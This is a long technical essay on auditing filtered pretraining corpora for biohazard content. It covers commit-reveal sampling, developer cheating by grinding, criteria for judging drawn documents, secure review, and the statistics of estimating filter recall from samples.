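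A corpus audit doesn't need its sample within seconds, so the developer could publish its root in a transparency log and name a beacon round scheduled for a week later. Small clock errors would then no longer matter, and outsiders would have time to save copies of the log before the draw.

### Grinding

A developer can cheat without predicting the beacon by committing to many versions of the same corpus, waiting for the draws, and showing the auditor only a version whose sample contains nothing bad. This is known as grinding. The versions can be identical except for their salts, their order or one dummy document. Each has a different hash, so the same beacon value selects a different sample from each.

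A developer can make a new version of a Merkle tree by changing one document's salt and recomputing only about 30 hashes.

If a single audit catches the problem with probability P, a developer with g attempts escapes unless all of them would be caught. That happens with probability P^g, so the developer's chance of escape is 1 − P^g.

Karamuk and colleagues give the example of drawing 100 items from a set of 1,000 that contains ten bad ones. One audit finds at least one bad item with probability 0.65, so the developer escapes with probability 0.35. With five hidden attempts, the chance of detection falls to 0.65^5, about 0.12, and the chance of escape rises to 0.88. When 50 of the items are bad, five attempts raise the chance of escape only from 0.0045 to 0.022.

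With enough attempts, a developer can also defeat strong audits by grinding. The developer has better-than-even odds of escaping detection at least once in 14 attempts if each audit has a 95% chance of detection, or in about 70 attempts if the chance is 99%. A script could register that many commitments in minutes.

### One commitment per name

NoCherry counters grinding by having each server accept only one commitment from a given signing key under a given audit name. The auditor fixes the name in advance, along with the servers whose receipts it will require. As long as one of those servers follows the rule, at most one version of the corpus can collect all the receipts. If a developer registers one version with some of the servers and another with the rest, neither version has all the receipts, and the auditor rejects both.

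This is stricter than the project's earlier design. In a draft of NoCherry's *Commit-Reveal Protocol Specification*, servers reported how many commitments a key had made in the past hour and month but never refused one. The project's introduction suggested committing the same item repeatedly to get new draws for continuing audits. Since the same page described revealing the data as optional, a dishonest user could have committed repeatedly and revealed only the favorable draws.

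The name rule still depends on knowing who controls a key. Anyone can create a new signing key, so a developer could register one version under its own key and four under keys that appear to belong to strangers. The auditor therefore has to accept only the key and name agreed beforehand. For a pretraining corpus this should be manageable, because the developer is a known company and the audit contract could state the key and a name such as "retained corpus of model X, first audit". A transparency log of unlabelled roots would not be enough, since the developer could log five roots and later claim only the one with the most favorable random draw.

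### Abandoned draws

The beacon value is public, so the developer learns which documents the draw selected before the auditor sees any receipt. If the sample looks bad, the developer could hide the receipts, claim that one of the servers was down and ask to start again under a new name. The excuse would be believable, because even with the better of the two anchor-selection methods that Karamuk and colleagues tested, 14 of 140 trials failed to complete at all three servers.

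The auditor therefore shouldn't rely on receipts that the developer forwards. After the draw, the auditor asks every required server which commitments it holds under the agreed name. If any server holds one signed by the developer, the audit uses that commitment, and the developer fails unless it can produce all the receipts and open the selected documents. The developer also fails if the servers hold two different signed commitments under that name. The auditor accepts a new name only if every server answers and none lists the old one. A dishonest server can't frame the developer with a fake commitment, because it can't forge the developer's signature.

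The drawback is that an honest developer fails the audit if one server breaks down at the wrong moment. A longer wait before the draw would make this much less likely by giving the developer time to resend its commitment. The auditor also has to ask before the servers delete their records, which the earlier draft had them do after one month by default.

### Documents that the developer doesn't open

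Even when the draw is fair, a developer may fail to produce some of the selected documents. If the auditor skipped these and drew replacements, the developer could claim to have lost every hazardous document in the sample and pass every time. Counting a selected document without an opening as a failure prevents this. It also catches a developer that filled part of the list with hashes that match no document.

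Eastlake's method skips anyone who turns out to be ineligible and moves on to the next person. That works for a committee because the IETF's records determine who is eligible. But in a corpus audit, the party that withholds a document benefits from its absence.

Auditing practice in other fields supports the strict rule. When auditors testing a company's controls can't examine a selected item, the PCAOB tells them to ordinarily count it as a deviation. Election auditors sometimes draw a ballot that the manifest lists but nobody can find. *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (Bañuelos and Stark, 2012) proves that the audit remains conservative if auditors treat such a ballot as the one that would count most against the reported result. The auditors need not assume anything about missing ballots they didn't draw. *MERGE* (2024), a proposal for verifiable in-person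 voting at remote locations, adopts this approach for paper ballots delayed or lost in the mail.

Lawful deletions are the hard case because the strict rule penalizes the developer for complying with, for example, someone's request to erase a document.

The size of the problem depends on how rare hazardous documents are. Suppose that lawful requests have removed 46,000 of the 460 million documents, or one in 10,000. A sample of 10,000 would have about a 63% chance of including at least one removed document, but only about a 10% chance of including one of the 5,000 hazardous documents that the filter missed in the running example. If the auditor treated every erased document as hazardous, an honest developer would usually look far worse than it was. Election auditors can use this worst-case rule because a few missing ballots are rarely significant compared with the margin of victory, but an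 audit for very rare hazards has no such margin.

If the developer logs its deletions before the draw, the auditor can treat the erased documents as a separate group, report the result for the documents the developer could open, and state how many it could not check. A dishonest developer could still hide hazardous documents in the erased group, and in the example all 5,000 would fit easily. The auditor should therefore ask for evidence of the deletion requests. Under PCAOB's standard, auditors should similarly look for other evidence when items missing from an account balance could change the conclusion, and consider whether the reason they are missing casts doubt on management's integrity. Where the law allows enough time, the auditor could also check each document before the developer erases it and sign a record of the result.

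Erasure requests that arrive after the draw need stricter treatment. Anyone can write one, so a developer could arrange a request for an embarrassing document that the draw had just selected. The auditor should count documents with such late requests as failures, and keep the time between the draw and the opening to a few hours so that few honest requests arrive in between.

### When a small chance of detection is enough

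An audit that usually misses a violation can still discourage it if the penalty is large. Let p be the probability that the audit catches a cheating developer, G the gain from cheating undetected, and R the penalty if caught. A developer that cheats gains G with probability 1 − p and loses R with probability p. On average it receives:

(1 − p) × G − p × R

An honest developer receives zero in this comparison, so cheating doesn't pay if (1 − p) × G ≤ p × R. Adding p × G to both sides gives G ≤ p × (G + R), or:

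p ≥ G ÷ (G + R)

To deter cheating, the penalty must be at least nine times the gain if the chance of detection is 10%, and at least 19 times if it is 5%. Five hidden attempts reduce a 10% chance of detection to one in 100,000, and the penalty would then have to be 99,999 times the gain.

The formula assumes that the developer is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average outcome, and that it knows p, G and R. It also assumes that the penalty always follows detection and that the developer loses its whole gain if caught. The last assumption is doubtful for a model that has already been on sale for months. If the developer keeps the gain either way, the condition becomes p ≥ G ÷ R, and a 10% chance of detection requires a penalty of at least ten times the gain.

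Karamuk and colleagues apply the formula to a single bad item, so p is the share of items drawn. With 10,000 draws from 460 million documents, p is one in 46,000, and no realistic penalty would be large enough. But a developer that skips its filter leaves many thousands of hazardous documents in the corpus, and the relevant p is then the chance that the auditor draws at least one of them and recognises it.

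The Illinois law sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation. If that were the developer's only loss and the audit had a 10% chance of catching the developer, the penalty would deter cheating only where the gain was below about $111,000. Lost customers and damaged trust could make the total loss much larger than the fine, though these are harder to predict. No penalty would deter errors caused by a filter bug that the developer doesn't know about.

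## Judging a drawn document against declared hazard criteria

Once the developer has opened the selected documents, the auditor can check in two ways whether each one belongs in a filtered corpus. In a conformance check, the auditor reruns the declared filter on the document and confirms that the filter keeps it. In a content check, the auditor judges whether the document is hazardous, regardless of the filter's result.

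### How the two checks can disagree

Suppose the draw picks a post from a home-brewing forum. The writer calls a dangerous bacterium "the bug" and explains in kitchen language how to keep it alive and grow more of it. The post contains none of the terms on O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list, which are mostly specialist ones such as "phlebovirus" and "siderophore metabolism", so their filter would keep it without running the classifier. The auditor reruns the filter and gets the same result, so the post passes the conformance check. But a microbiologist who reads the post recognises instructions for growing a pathogen, so it fails the content check.

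A harmless document can also fail the conformance check. A newspaper article about vaccine prices might mention "coronaviruses", "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics". All three terms are on the list, so the strong filter would remove the article, and it fails the check if it turns up in the retained corpus. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed some of the documents their filters had removed and found that non-technical articles about the COVID-19 pandemic were a common false positive.

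A developer that ran the declared filter on every document will pass every conformance check, because the retained corpus contains only documents the filter kept. The check is still worth running because it quickly reveals when the filter was never run. In the running example, the filter removes 40 million of 500 million raw documents, or 8%. If the developer had skipped it, about 800 documents in a sample of 10,000 would fail the conformance check, while a content check would find only about ten hazardous ones. Skipping the filter for one typical source that makes up 1% of the corpus would still produce about eight failures in that sample.

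But a useless filter also passes a conformance check. If a developer declares a list of three keywords and applies it faithfully, every retained document conforms, and only the content check can find hazardous documents the filter missed.

### Criteria that two reviewers read the same way

Two experts told to look for "dangerous biology" could disagree about a textbook chapter on growing bacteria, so the content check needs written criteria. The simplest are lists of topics that count and topics that don't. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used such lists in experiments on removing medical text, their harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They included treatments, human physiology and virology, and excluded related subjects such as psychiatry, epidemiology and childcare. Naming the excluded subjects settles many cases in advance, but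 not an article on how flu spreads through a school, which involves both virology and epidemiology.

Topic lists also don't measure how useful a text would be to an attacker, which a scored rubric can capture. For *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific safety risks, experts scored each item from 1 to 4 on both executability (roughly, how directly someone could act on it) and net-new risk (how much it adds to existing dangers). They also gave an overall harmfulness score by intuition. Separate scores show reviewers where they disagree, such as over whether the steps would work or whether they are already in textbooks.

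The *SciHazard* experts spent an average of 1.47 hours on each item, plus 0.62 hours on each of two rounds of quality review. At that rate, one person would need more than 13 years of full-time work to judge 10,000 documents. An audit would therefore have to start with a quick reading, at perhaps a minute per document, and apply the rubric only to the few that look suspicious.

Many rubrics have a middle grade. In *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), a project on detecting unsafe reasoning by AI models, three experts labelled samples as harmful, potentially harmful or safe. The middle label included benign advice that someone could misuse, and a good deal of microbiology fits that description. An audit with a middle grade has to state beforehand whether that grade counts as hazardous.

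O'Brien and colleagues told the language model that labelled their web documents to mark borderline text as hazardous, and to lean the same way for technical text about COVID. This suits a filter, because a false alarm removes only one harmless page. In an audit, the same rule would lead auditors to blame the developer for misses that most experts would dispute.

Worked borderline cases can settle such doubts better than a general rule. If the criterion were "gives usable steps for obtaining, growing or spreading a listed pathogen", the cases might look like this:

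| Document | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| News report naming the strain used in an attack | Not hazardous | It contains no steps |
| Hospital manual on disinfecting surfaces | Not hazardous | The steps are protective |
| Forum post with growing instructions in slang | Hazardous | The steps work, whatever the vocabulary |
| Thriller with convincing but wrong instructions | Not hazardous, if an expert confirms the error | Nobody could use the steps |
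| Paper reporting a risky experiment, with the methods in a separate file | Partial | The steps are in another document |

Reviewers then need practice applying the criteria. Annotators for *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a content moderation benchmark, started with a shared pilot set chosen for its ambiguities. The aim was to agree on when a rule applies and when a case is "underdetermined", without forcing agreement on inherently ambiguous cases.

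### Fixing the criteria before the draw

Reviewers tend to change criteria once they start using them. Four mental health professionals labelled the data for *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a benchmark on detecting mental health crises. They added a child abuse category after the first round, and by the third they were separating past from ongoing events. Such changes are good practice when building a dataset, but in an audit they would come after both parties had seen the sample.

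A small change to the definition of a hazardous document could then decide the result. At 90% recall in the running example, one retained document in 9,200 is hazardous, so a sample of 10,000 contains about one. If the developer can argue for a narrower definition after seeing that document, the sample counts as clean. An auditor eager to find a hazard could widen the definition just as easily.

Reviewers should practise on documents from outside the sample and finish revising the criteria before the draw. The developer can then log a hash of the criteria alongside the corpus roots. If the criteria don't settle how to classify a drawn document, the auditor can record it as underdetermined and report the result with and without it. Any improvement to the criteria's wording has to wait for the next audit.

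### Whether to publish the criteria

A developer could also declare criteria so narrow that almost nothing meets them. If the criteria were published, outside experts could notice, for example, that a list covers viruses but omits toxins. The public could also compare developers, since a residual rate of one in 100,000 means little if nobody knows what counted as hazardous.

The objection to publishing good criteria is that their detail could help an attacker. A list of topics ranked by danger shows where to look first. One of *SciHazard*'s annotations records the bottlenecks that make a virus hard to turn into a weapon, which helps a reviewer judge the risk but would also interest someone trying to overcome them. Publication is also irreversible, a point that Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) makes about high-risk biological data on the open web.

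The objection to publishing the criteria is stronger the more they add to what is already public. O'Brien and colleagues took their keywords from published papers, and printing a random 100 of them probably helped no one do harm. But they redacted the list of hazardous categories from their published prompts, so although readers can inspect the filter's code, they can't fully judge whether it targeted the right material.

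Axios reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework that would restrict only a narrow set of biological data. A developer could treat audit criteria similarly by publishing the topics, the scoring scale and the harmless borderline cases, and putting details about particular agents in a confidential annex. It would publish a salted hash of the annex and show the text to the auditor and a regulator. Outsiders would still have to trust those readers to object if the annex contained a hidden exemption, but this seems a smaller drawback than those of full secrecy or full publication.

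### Passages, documents and groups of documents

The criteria must also define how much text a reviewer judges at once. A content check can follow O'Brien and colleagues' classifier and count a whole document as hazardous if any passage in it is. Otherwise, a reviewer could pass a 300-page manual about something else that contains 20 lines of hazardous instructions.

Rathi and Radford used a classifier to label individual tokens in a large collection of educational web pages and measure how widely medical text was scattered. Around 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, about 40% contained some but no more than 10%, and 37% were more than 10% medical. When they classified whole documents instead, they flagged 18% of them, and only half of the tokens in those documents were medical.

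These figures are rough. The token classifier had an error rate of about 11% against noisy reference labels, so some documents flagged as having a few medical tokens may have had none. Medicine is also a far more common subject than weapons-related biology, so the proportions would be very different for a rare hazard.

Scattered text can still teach a model. Rathi and Radford point to GPT-2, an early language model whose English training documents contained occasional French phrases, and from which researchers could elicit basic French. Their own experiments suggest something similar. An unfiltered model did as well on medical text as their largest model trained with whole documents removed, using about a thirtieth of the computing power. Matching their largest model trained with individual tokens removed took less than a seven-thousandth. Medical passages left in mostly non-medical documents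 probably explain part of the difference between the two methods.

If a developer filters tokens, the auditor needs to know which ones. Rathi and Radford tried two methods. One replaces each unwanted token with a placeholder, so the text in the corpus is already clean. The other, loss masking, leaves the text in place but does not train the model to predict the unwanted tokens, so an auditor who opened the document would find the hazardous passage intact. The committed record would therefore have to list the masked positions, and the criteria would have to state whether masked text counts. Arguably it should, because the model still reads those tokens as context and may learn something from them.

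Hazardous content can also be split across documents, such as a forum thread that spreads a procedure over six posts, each harmless on its own. The chance that a random sample of 10,000 documents from 460 million contains two particular posts is about one in two billion, so reviewers will almost never see the pieces together. An auditor who draws a suspicious fragment can use the source field in the record to ask for the rest of the thread, and report those documents separately from the random sample. If none of the posts looks suspicious alone, random reading will not find the procedure.

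Rathi and Radford note that some text improves a model's abilities in a subject without containing knowledge of it. Even a correct reading of a document's content is therefore only a proxy for what a model learns from it.

### An outside search of a private training set

One outside check of private training text has already taken place, and OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* gives an account of it. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, ran the demonstration with EleutherAI, which hosted the data and played the part of the developer. The outside evaluator never had direct access to the documents:

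1. The evaluator studied mock data with the same structure as the real data but no private content.
2. It wrote a search program and tested it on the mock data.
3. EleutherAI reviewed the code, with the right to request changes, and approved it.
4. The program ran on the private data.
5. EleutherAI inspected the results and released only a summary.

The data consisted of over 200,000 documents, mostly ordinary web text, plus a UK AI Security Institute collection with many documents on the target subjects. These subjects were three relatively benign biological agents that stood in for dangerous ones: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). The program ranked documents with TF-IDF, a standard search method that favours documents in which an otherwise rare word occurs often, and flagged roughly 60.

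| Agent searched for | Relevant documents that the search found (recall) | Results that were relevant (precision) | Share of the collection flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bacillus subtilis* | 79% | 79% | 0.01% |
| Influenza virus | 57% | 21% | 0.03% |
| RSV | 60% | 11% | 0.03% |

Here precision and recall describe the search rather than a filter. The search for RSV missed two in five of the relevant documents, and nearly nine in ten of its results were irrelevant. The search for "subtilis" did better, probably because the name has fewer variants. Many of the missed documents were about products and reagents. The shares in the table add up to about 140 documents, so the three lists must have overlapped heavily if the total was 60. Neither organisation explains this in its account.

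The two organisations could calculate recall only because they knew which documents were relevant. In a real audit nobody would know this, and EleutherAI advises evaluators to measure their method's accuracy before they run it on hidden data. A keyword search, like a keyword filter, would also miss the home-brewing post. It can complement a random draw by covering the whole corpus, but it can't replace reading the drawn documents.

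EleutherAI also chose what the evaluator received. A developer with that power could leave out embarrassing results or run the program on a different dataset. OpenMined and EleutherAI left it to future work to prove that the evaluation ran as specified on the promised data. A Merkle root would solve part of this problem, because the program could check each document against the root before searching it.

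### Reviewer errors and second readers

Reviewers miss hazardous documents when they lack the expertise or the language, skim a long document, or lose concentration after thousands of harmless pages. They may also miss more if the developer pays the auditor, which creates a commercial incentive to overlook hazards. Reviewers also raise false alarms, often because a frightening subject makes an ordinary text look dangerous.

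An auditor can measure how often reviewers miss hazardous documents by planting known ones among the drawn documents, without telling the reviewers which they are. The planted documents should vary in style, because a set made up only of scientific papers won't show whether reviewers recognise hazardous instructions written in slang.

A second reader can correct the first reader's errors if the two work independently. For *RuleSafe-VL*, two annotators worked separately on the moderation rules, and a third person resolved their disagreements. The *CRADLE Bench* team labelled everything twice for three rounds, then switched to one reader per item once agreement was satisfactory. *ChineseHarm-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of harmful Chinese text, used single readers after three rounds of calibration, citing limited time and money.

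Having a second reader check only the documents the first flagged saves work and removes false alarms, but it leaves every miss in place. The second reader should therefore also read a random share of the documents the first called harmless. *DANGERLENS* (2026), a study of dangerous content inside safety-trained models, had one annotator rate 700 items and a second rate 100 of them. The two agreed on 94% of those 100, under a tolerance rule set in advance.

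Raw agreement of this kind means little when almost every document is harmless. If two reviewers each flag ten documents out of 10,000, with none in common, they still agree on 99.8% of the sample. Kappa statistics correct for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In this example kappa is about zero. The *GuardTrace-VL* annotators reached a kappa of 0.74, but on a subset where their first votes had conflicted.

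Some disagreement isn't error. *Bielik Guard* (2026), which presents safety classifiers for Polish text, does not report agreement, on the grounds that such figures assume each text has one correct label. Rejecting that assumption is reasonable for vulgarity or hate speech, but an audit can't reject it entirely, because a claim about recall assumes that there is a definite number of hazardous documents to find.

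Language models could do some of the reading. In *DANGERLENS*, the human annotator confirmed 107 of the 110 terms that an automated judge had rated as explicit hazards. This suggests that the judge raised few false alarms at the top of its scale, but it doesn't show how many hazards the judge missed. An automated reviewer that resembles the developer's filter would tend to miss the same documents as the filter, so the content check would add little to the conformance check.

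### Reading confidential and hazardous text

Outsiders have inspected private training data before, in copyright lawsuits. Futurism reported that representatives of authors suing OpenAI could view its training data in a secure room at the company's San Francisco headquarters, on a computer with no internet access. They could take notes but could not make copies or bring their own electronics. News publishers later inspected the data in their own cases. According to OpenAI, as reported by Press Gazette, the company installed hundreds of software tools for the publishers, but they delayed the process for months and made hundreds of irrelevant requests. An audit contract should specify in advance which tools and how much time are allowed.

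The room creates a problem that did not arise in the lawsuits. The auditor has to check each document against the published root, and a developer who owns the computer could make it display "valid" beside any text. The auditor should therefore install the checking software on a machine that both sides have inspected and sealed.

Personal information is hard to redact because deleting even a name changes the document's hash. The developer could avoid this by hashing each document in small salted pieces, then withholding any piece that contains personal information and supplying only its hash. The auditor would have to limit how much text the developer can withhold, or the developer could hide a hazardous paragraph by labeling it personal data.

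Vetted reviewers should read hazardous text, particularly samples from the discarded set. Reading it can also be distressing. Annotators for *DANGERLENS* could take breaks and skip items. Auditors can offer reviewers the same options, as long as another reviewer reads any skipped document.

Software could reduce how much people have to read. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) suggests that several companies could use secure multi-party computation, a set of cryptographic methods for calculating a joint result without sharing the inputs, to check their combined training sets for safety problems. A more developed option is a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts its memory and signs a hash of the software it is running, so outsiders can verify which program will handle their data.

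In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested a private Google DeepMind model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on another organisation's private safety questions without either side seeing the other's material. Each side could also hide parts of its code, because the system they used allowed the hidden parts to call only approved functions that can't send data out.

For a corpus audit, the developer would load the opened documents, and the auditor would load an automated judge and its confidential criteria. The program would check the documents against the root, apply the criteria and release only the verdicts. Nobody has reported doing this with a pretraining corpus. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that such a system protects its users only if the chip maker and the cloud provider don't collude. A person would still have to read the documents the judge flagged and some that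 it passed.

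## What a sample shows about filter recall

Suppose for now that reviewers judge every drawn document correctly. The auditor then knows how many hazardous documents the sample contained and has to estimate how many are in the rest of the retained corpus. The count will often be zero, which may be only very weak evidence that the rest contains few or none.

### The chance of drawing a hazardous document

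Let a retained corpus of n documents contain k hazardous ones, and let the auditor draw m documents at random. The first is harmless with probability (n − k) ÷ n. If it is harmless, n − 1 documents remain, of which n − k − 1 are harmless, so the second is harmless with probability (n − k − 1) ÷ (n − 1). Multiplying m such fractions gives the chance that the whole sample is clean. The chance P of drawing at least one hazardous document is therefore:

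P = 1 − [(n − k) ÷ n] × [(n − k − 1) ÷ (n − 1)] × … × [(n − k − m + 1) ÷ (n − m + 1)]

When the sample is a tiny part of the corpus, drawing it hardly changes the mix that remains. Each fraction is then close to 1 − r, where r now stands for the residual rate, k ÷ n, and the formula shortens to:

P ≈ 1 − (1 − r)^m

The short formula gives a slightly low probability because each harmless document drawn raises the proportion of hazardous ones among those left. In the example from Karamuk and colleagues, with 100 draws from 1,000 items of which ten are bad, the exact probability of drawing at least one bad item is 65.3%, and the short formula gives 63.4%. For 276,000 documents drawn from a corpus of 460 million with 5,000 hazardous ones, both formulas give 95.0%.

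The corpus size n doesn't appear in the short formula, so an auditor learns as much about the residual rate from 10,000 documents out of 460 million as from 10,000 out of 46 million. However, the probability that a sample of m documents includes one particular document is m ÷ n. Even a sample of 276,000 from the 460-million-document corpus would have only a 0.06% chance of including the most dangerous document.

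All of this assumes one draw. A developer that could redraw in secret, by grinding, would escape more often.

### What a clean sample rules out

An auditor who finds nothing in m documents can't conclude that the residual rate is zero, but can rule out high rates. The usual convention is to rule out any rate at which a clean sample would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate left standing satisfies (1 − r)^m = 0.05, so:

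r = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3 ÷ m

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After a clean sample, the rate is at most three divided by the sample size, with 95% confidence.

A clean sample of 1,000 documents therefore puts the residual rate at 0.3% or less. In the running example, that allows up to 1.4 million hazardous documents in the retained corpus, more than the 500,000 (0.1%) in the raw corpus. The result is compatible with no filtering at all, since 37% of such samples would come out clean even if the developer had never run its filter.

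With 10,000 clean documents, the limit falls to 0.03%, or 138,000 documents. That would show that the filter had removed most of the 500,000, but its recall could still be as low as 72%.

### How large the sample has to be

The table applies the formula to the running example, with 500,000 hazardous documents in the raw corpus and 460 million documents retained.

| Recall | Hazardous documents missed | Residual rate | Chance that 10,000 documents include a miss | Documents needed for a 95% chance |
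|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250,000 | 1 in 1,840 | 99.6% | 5,500 |
| 90% | 50,000 | 1 in 9,200 | 66% | 27,600 |
| 99% | 5,000 | 1 in 92,000 | 10% | 276,000 |
| 99.9% | 500 | 1 in 920,000 | 1% | 2.8 million |

If a filter misses a tenth as many documents, auditors must read ten times as many to check it. With a sample of a few thousand documents, they can detect a filter that barely works, but they can't tell a good filter from an excellent one.

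The last column gives the sample size that would probably include at least one hazardous document missed by a filter of the stated recall. A filter with 99% recall would leave about three hazardous documents, on average, in a sample of 276,000, so it would pass a test that requires a clean sample of that size only 5% of the time. A filter with 99.9% recall would pass about 74% of the time. An auditor who insists on a clean sample therefore in practice requires a filter with much better recall than the test certifies.

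Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that choosing documents more cleverly can't avoid most of this work. They study how many relevant items are left behind by filters that pick out items for people to review. The items their filter picks correspond to the discarded set, and those it leaves to the retained corpus.

The argument runs roughly as follows. Suppose an auditor passes a clean corpus after reading T documents. If 5,000 hazardous documents are then hidden at random positions in that corpus, the chance that the auditor reads any of them is at most T × 5,000 ÷ 460 million. If the auditor reads none, the evidence is the same as before, so the corpus passes again. An audit that passes clean corpora at least 95% of the time, and corrupted ones at most 5% of the time, must therefore read at least 0.9 × 92,000,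 or about 83,000, documents on average. This holds even if the auditor chooses each document based on the earlier ones and also reads the entire discarded set. A plain random sample of 276,000 documents is about 3.3 times that minimum.

The proof covers audits that must work wherever the documents the filter missed are. An auditor who correctly guesses where they are can use a smaller sample, and the first of the less demanding designs below relies on such a guess.

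### Why the auditor also needs the discarded set

A sample of the retained corpus measures only the residual rate, while recall also depends on how many hazardous documents the filter removed. In an example from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 1% of a collection is relevant and an audit shows that the relevant documents the filter missed make up no more than 0.5% of the collection, which guarantees a recall of only 50%.

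Reading only the documents a filter discarded doesn't establish its recall either. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that labels from those documents, however many there are, put no useful limit on what the filter missed, because every other document could be relevant without changing anything the auditor saw.

In their published test of the keyword list, O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B label about 75,000 web documents so that the test sets would include ordinary web pages. All of these documents came from those the list had already flagged, so the list could not miss any. Adding 1,027 such hazardous pages to 9,782 scientific papers and rewrites of papers raised the measured recall from 98.02% to 98.21%, which is the rise that 1,027 guaranteed catches would produce. The 98% figure therefore describes scientific text, and the list's recall on web pages remains unknown.

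In the same set of labels, Llama marked 8,538 of the 74,865 flagged pages, or 11.4%, as on the target subject. If those pages were typical of the 34.5 million documents that the list removed from the pretraining corpus, about 3.9 million of the removed documents were on target. Nobody reports a matching sample from the 375 million documents that the list let through. If recall were 90%, about one in 860 of those documents would be on target, and a sample of only 2,600 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. O'Brien and colleagues used a broad definition, and their target is about ten times as common as the hazard in the running example. Narrower definitions make hazards rarer, so audits need larger samples.

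### A recall estimate from two samples

Suppose the auditor reads 276,000 of the 460 million retained documents and finds three hazardous ones. Each sampled document represents about 1,667 retained documents, so the best estimate is that the filter missed about 5,000 hazardous documents.

Three is a small count, though, and another sample might well have contained one or six. The auditor can express this uncertainty with a pair of limits, using a method that the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934:

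- The upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer hits would occur only 2.5% of the time. That is an average of 8.77 hits per sample, which corresponds to about 14,600 misses.
- The lower limit is the rate at which three or more hits would occur only 2.5% of the time. That is an average of 0.62 hits, or about 1,000 misses.

If the auditor knew that the filter had removed 495,000 hazardous documents, recall would be between roughly 97.1% (495,000 ÷ 509,600) and 99.8% (495,000 ÷ 496,000).

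In practice, the auditor also has to estimate how many hazardous documents the filter removed, because the discarded set holds 40 million documents, nearly all of them harmless. A random sample of 10,000 of them would contain about 124 hazardous documents, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 413,000 to 590,000 for the whole set. For a cautious estimate of recall, the auditor combines the lower limit on hazardous documents removed, 413,000, with the upper limit on hazardous documents missed, 14,600. This gives 413,000 ÷ (413,000 + 14,600), or 96.6%. Each limit is wrong at most 2.5% of the time, so recall is at least 96.6% with 95% confidence.

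Reading the discarded set therefore adds less than 4% to the work and lowers the guaranteed recall by only half a percentage point. The three hits on the retained side cause nearly all the uncertainty. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) simulated searches of a collection of five million documents and found that putting about 80% of the reading into the unretrieved documents worked reasonably well across many conditions. A corpus audit should put an even larger share into the retained documents, because its misses are much rarer than the hazards in the discarded set.

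Recall estimates from small samples also tend to be too high. In one of Webber's examples, a search returns 2,000 documents, half of them relevant, and leaves 3,000 relevant ones among 100,000 others, so its true recall is 25%. If an evaluator samples 100 documents from each group, the average estimate is 31%. About one sample in 20 of the unreturned documents contains no relevant ones, and the estimate is then 100%. Webber points out that this gives people who evaluate their own work a reason to keep the sample small.

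A recall estimate therefore needs a confidence interval, and the method for calculating it matters. Many practitioners use the normal distribution, which fits rare events badly. In Webber's simulations of legal searches, 95% intervals calculated this way contained the true recall only 86% of the time. For one system in a 2009 evaluation of legal search tools, this method gave an interval of 49% to 107%, while Webber's preferred method gave 45% to 93%.

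Webber's method aims to be right 95% of the time on average over many situations, while Clopper and Pearson's guarantees at least 95% in each one but gives wider limits. The guarantee is better for an audit with a pass mark, because a developer might be in a situation where Webber's method is right less than 95% of the time.

### Fixing the plan before the sample

The limits hold only if the developer fixes the filter, and the auditor fixes the sample size, before anyone has read the sample. Suppose the auditor finds three misses, and the developer studies them, improves the keyword list and filters the corpus again. The auditor can learn almost nothing about the new filter's recall from the old sample, because the developer has tuned the filter to those documents. The auditor needs a new commitment and a fresh sample. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari apply this requirement even when the developer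 learns only that the audit failed.

An auditor who dislikes the result cannot keep drawing samples until it improves. Some statistical methods allow for repeated looks at the data, but the auditor has to choose one in advance.

A developer might submit several versions of its filter for audit, such as a strong, a weak and an extra-weak one, to see which pass. Each extra version is another chance for a bad filter to pass by luck, so every version needs a stricter test. For ten versions, the auditor would divide the 5% error allowance by ten, and each version would need a clean sample about 1.8 times as large.

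### The elusion test in legal review

Lawyers have a similar problem when they search millions of company documents for evidence in a lawsuit. Software picks out the likely documents, people review them, and the rest stay unread. In an elusion test, a reviewer checks a random sample of the unread documents to estimate elusion, the share of unread documents that are relevant. Elusion is the legal counterpart of the residual rate.

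Early practitioners of technology-assisted review often used a sample of 2,399 documents, which is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on this number. The number comes from a standard formula that assumes the worst case, in which half the documents are relevant.

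For a pretraining corpus, a margin of two percentage points would be 9.2 million documents. If a sample of 2,399 documents contains no hazardous ones, the rule of three gives a tighter limit of 0.125%, but this still allows 574,000 hazardous documents, more than the raw corpus contained. A sample of that size from the unfiltered corpus would contain no hazardous documents about 9% of the time.

The test works better for lawyers because relevant documents are more common in their collections. Between 0.3% and 11.5% of documents were relevant in the conditions that Webber modelled on real legal-search evaluations. Lawyers also usually know how many relevant documents their search found, because people read the documents it returns, whereas nobody reads the 40 million documents that a developer's filter removes.

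Even so, *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that vendors and commentators on the legal version have grossly exaggerated how accurately samples measure recall, and that describing a sample by its margin of error makes the estimate look more precise than it is. The margin applies to elusion, which can be small even when recall is poor. In the running example, a developer that never ran its filter would have an elusion of 0.1% and a recall of zero.

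### What reviewer error does to the estimate

In a sample of 276,000, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would produce about 276 false alarms in addition to the three true hits. An auditor who counted all 279 as true hits would estimate 465,000 misses and a recall of about 52%, although the filter's true recall is 99%.

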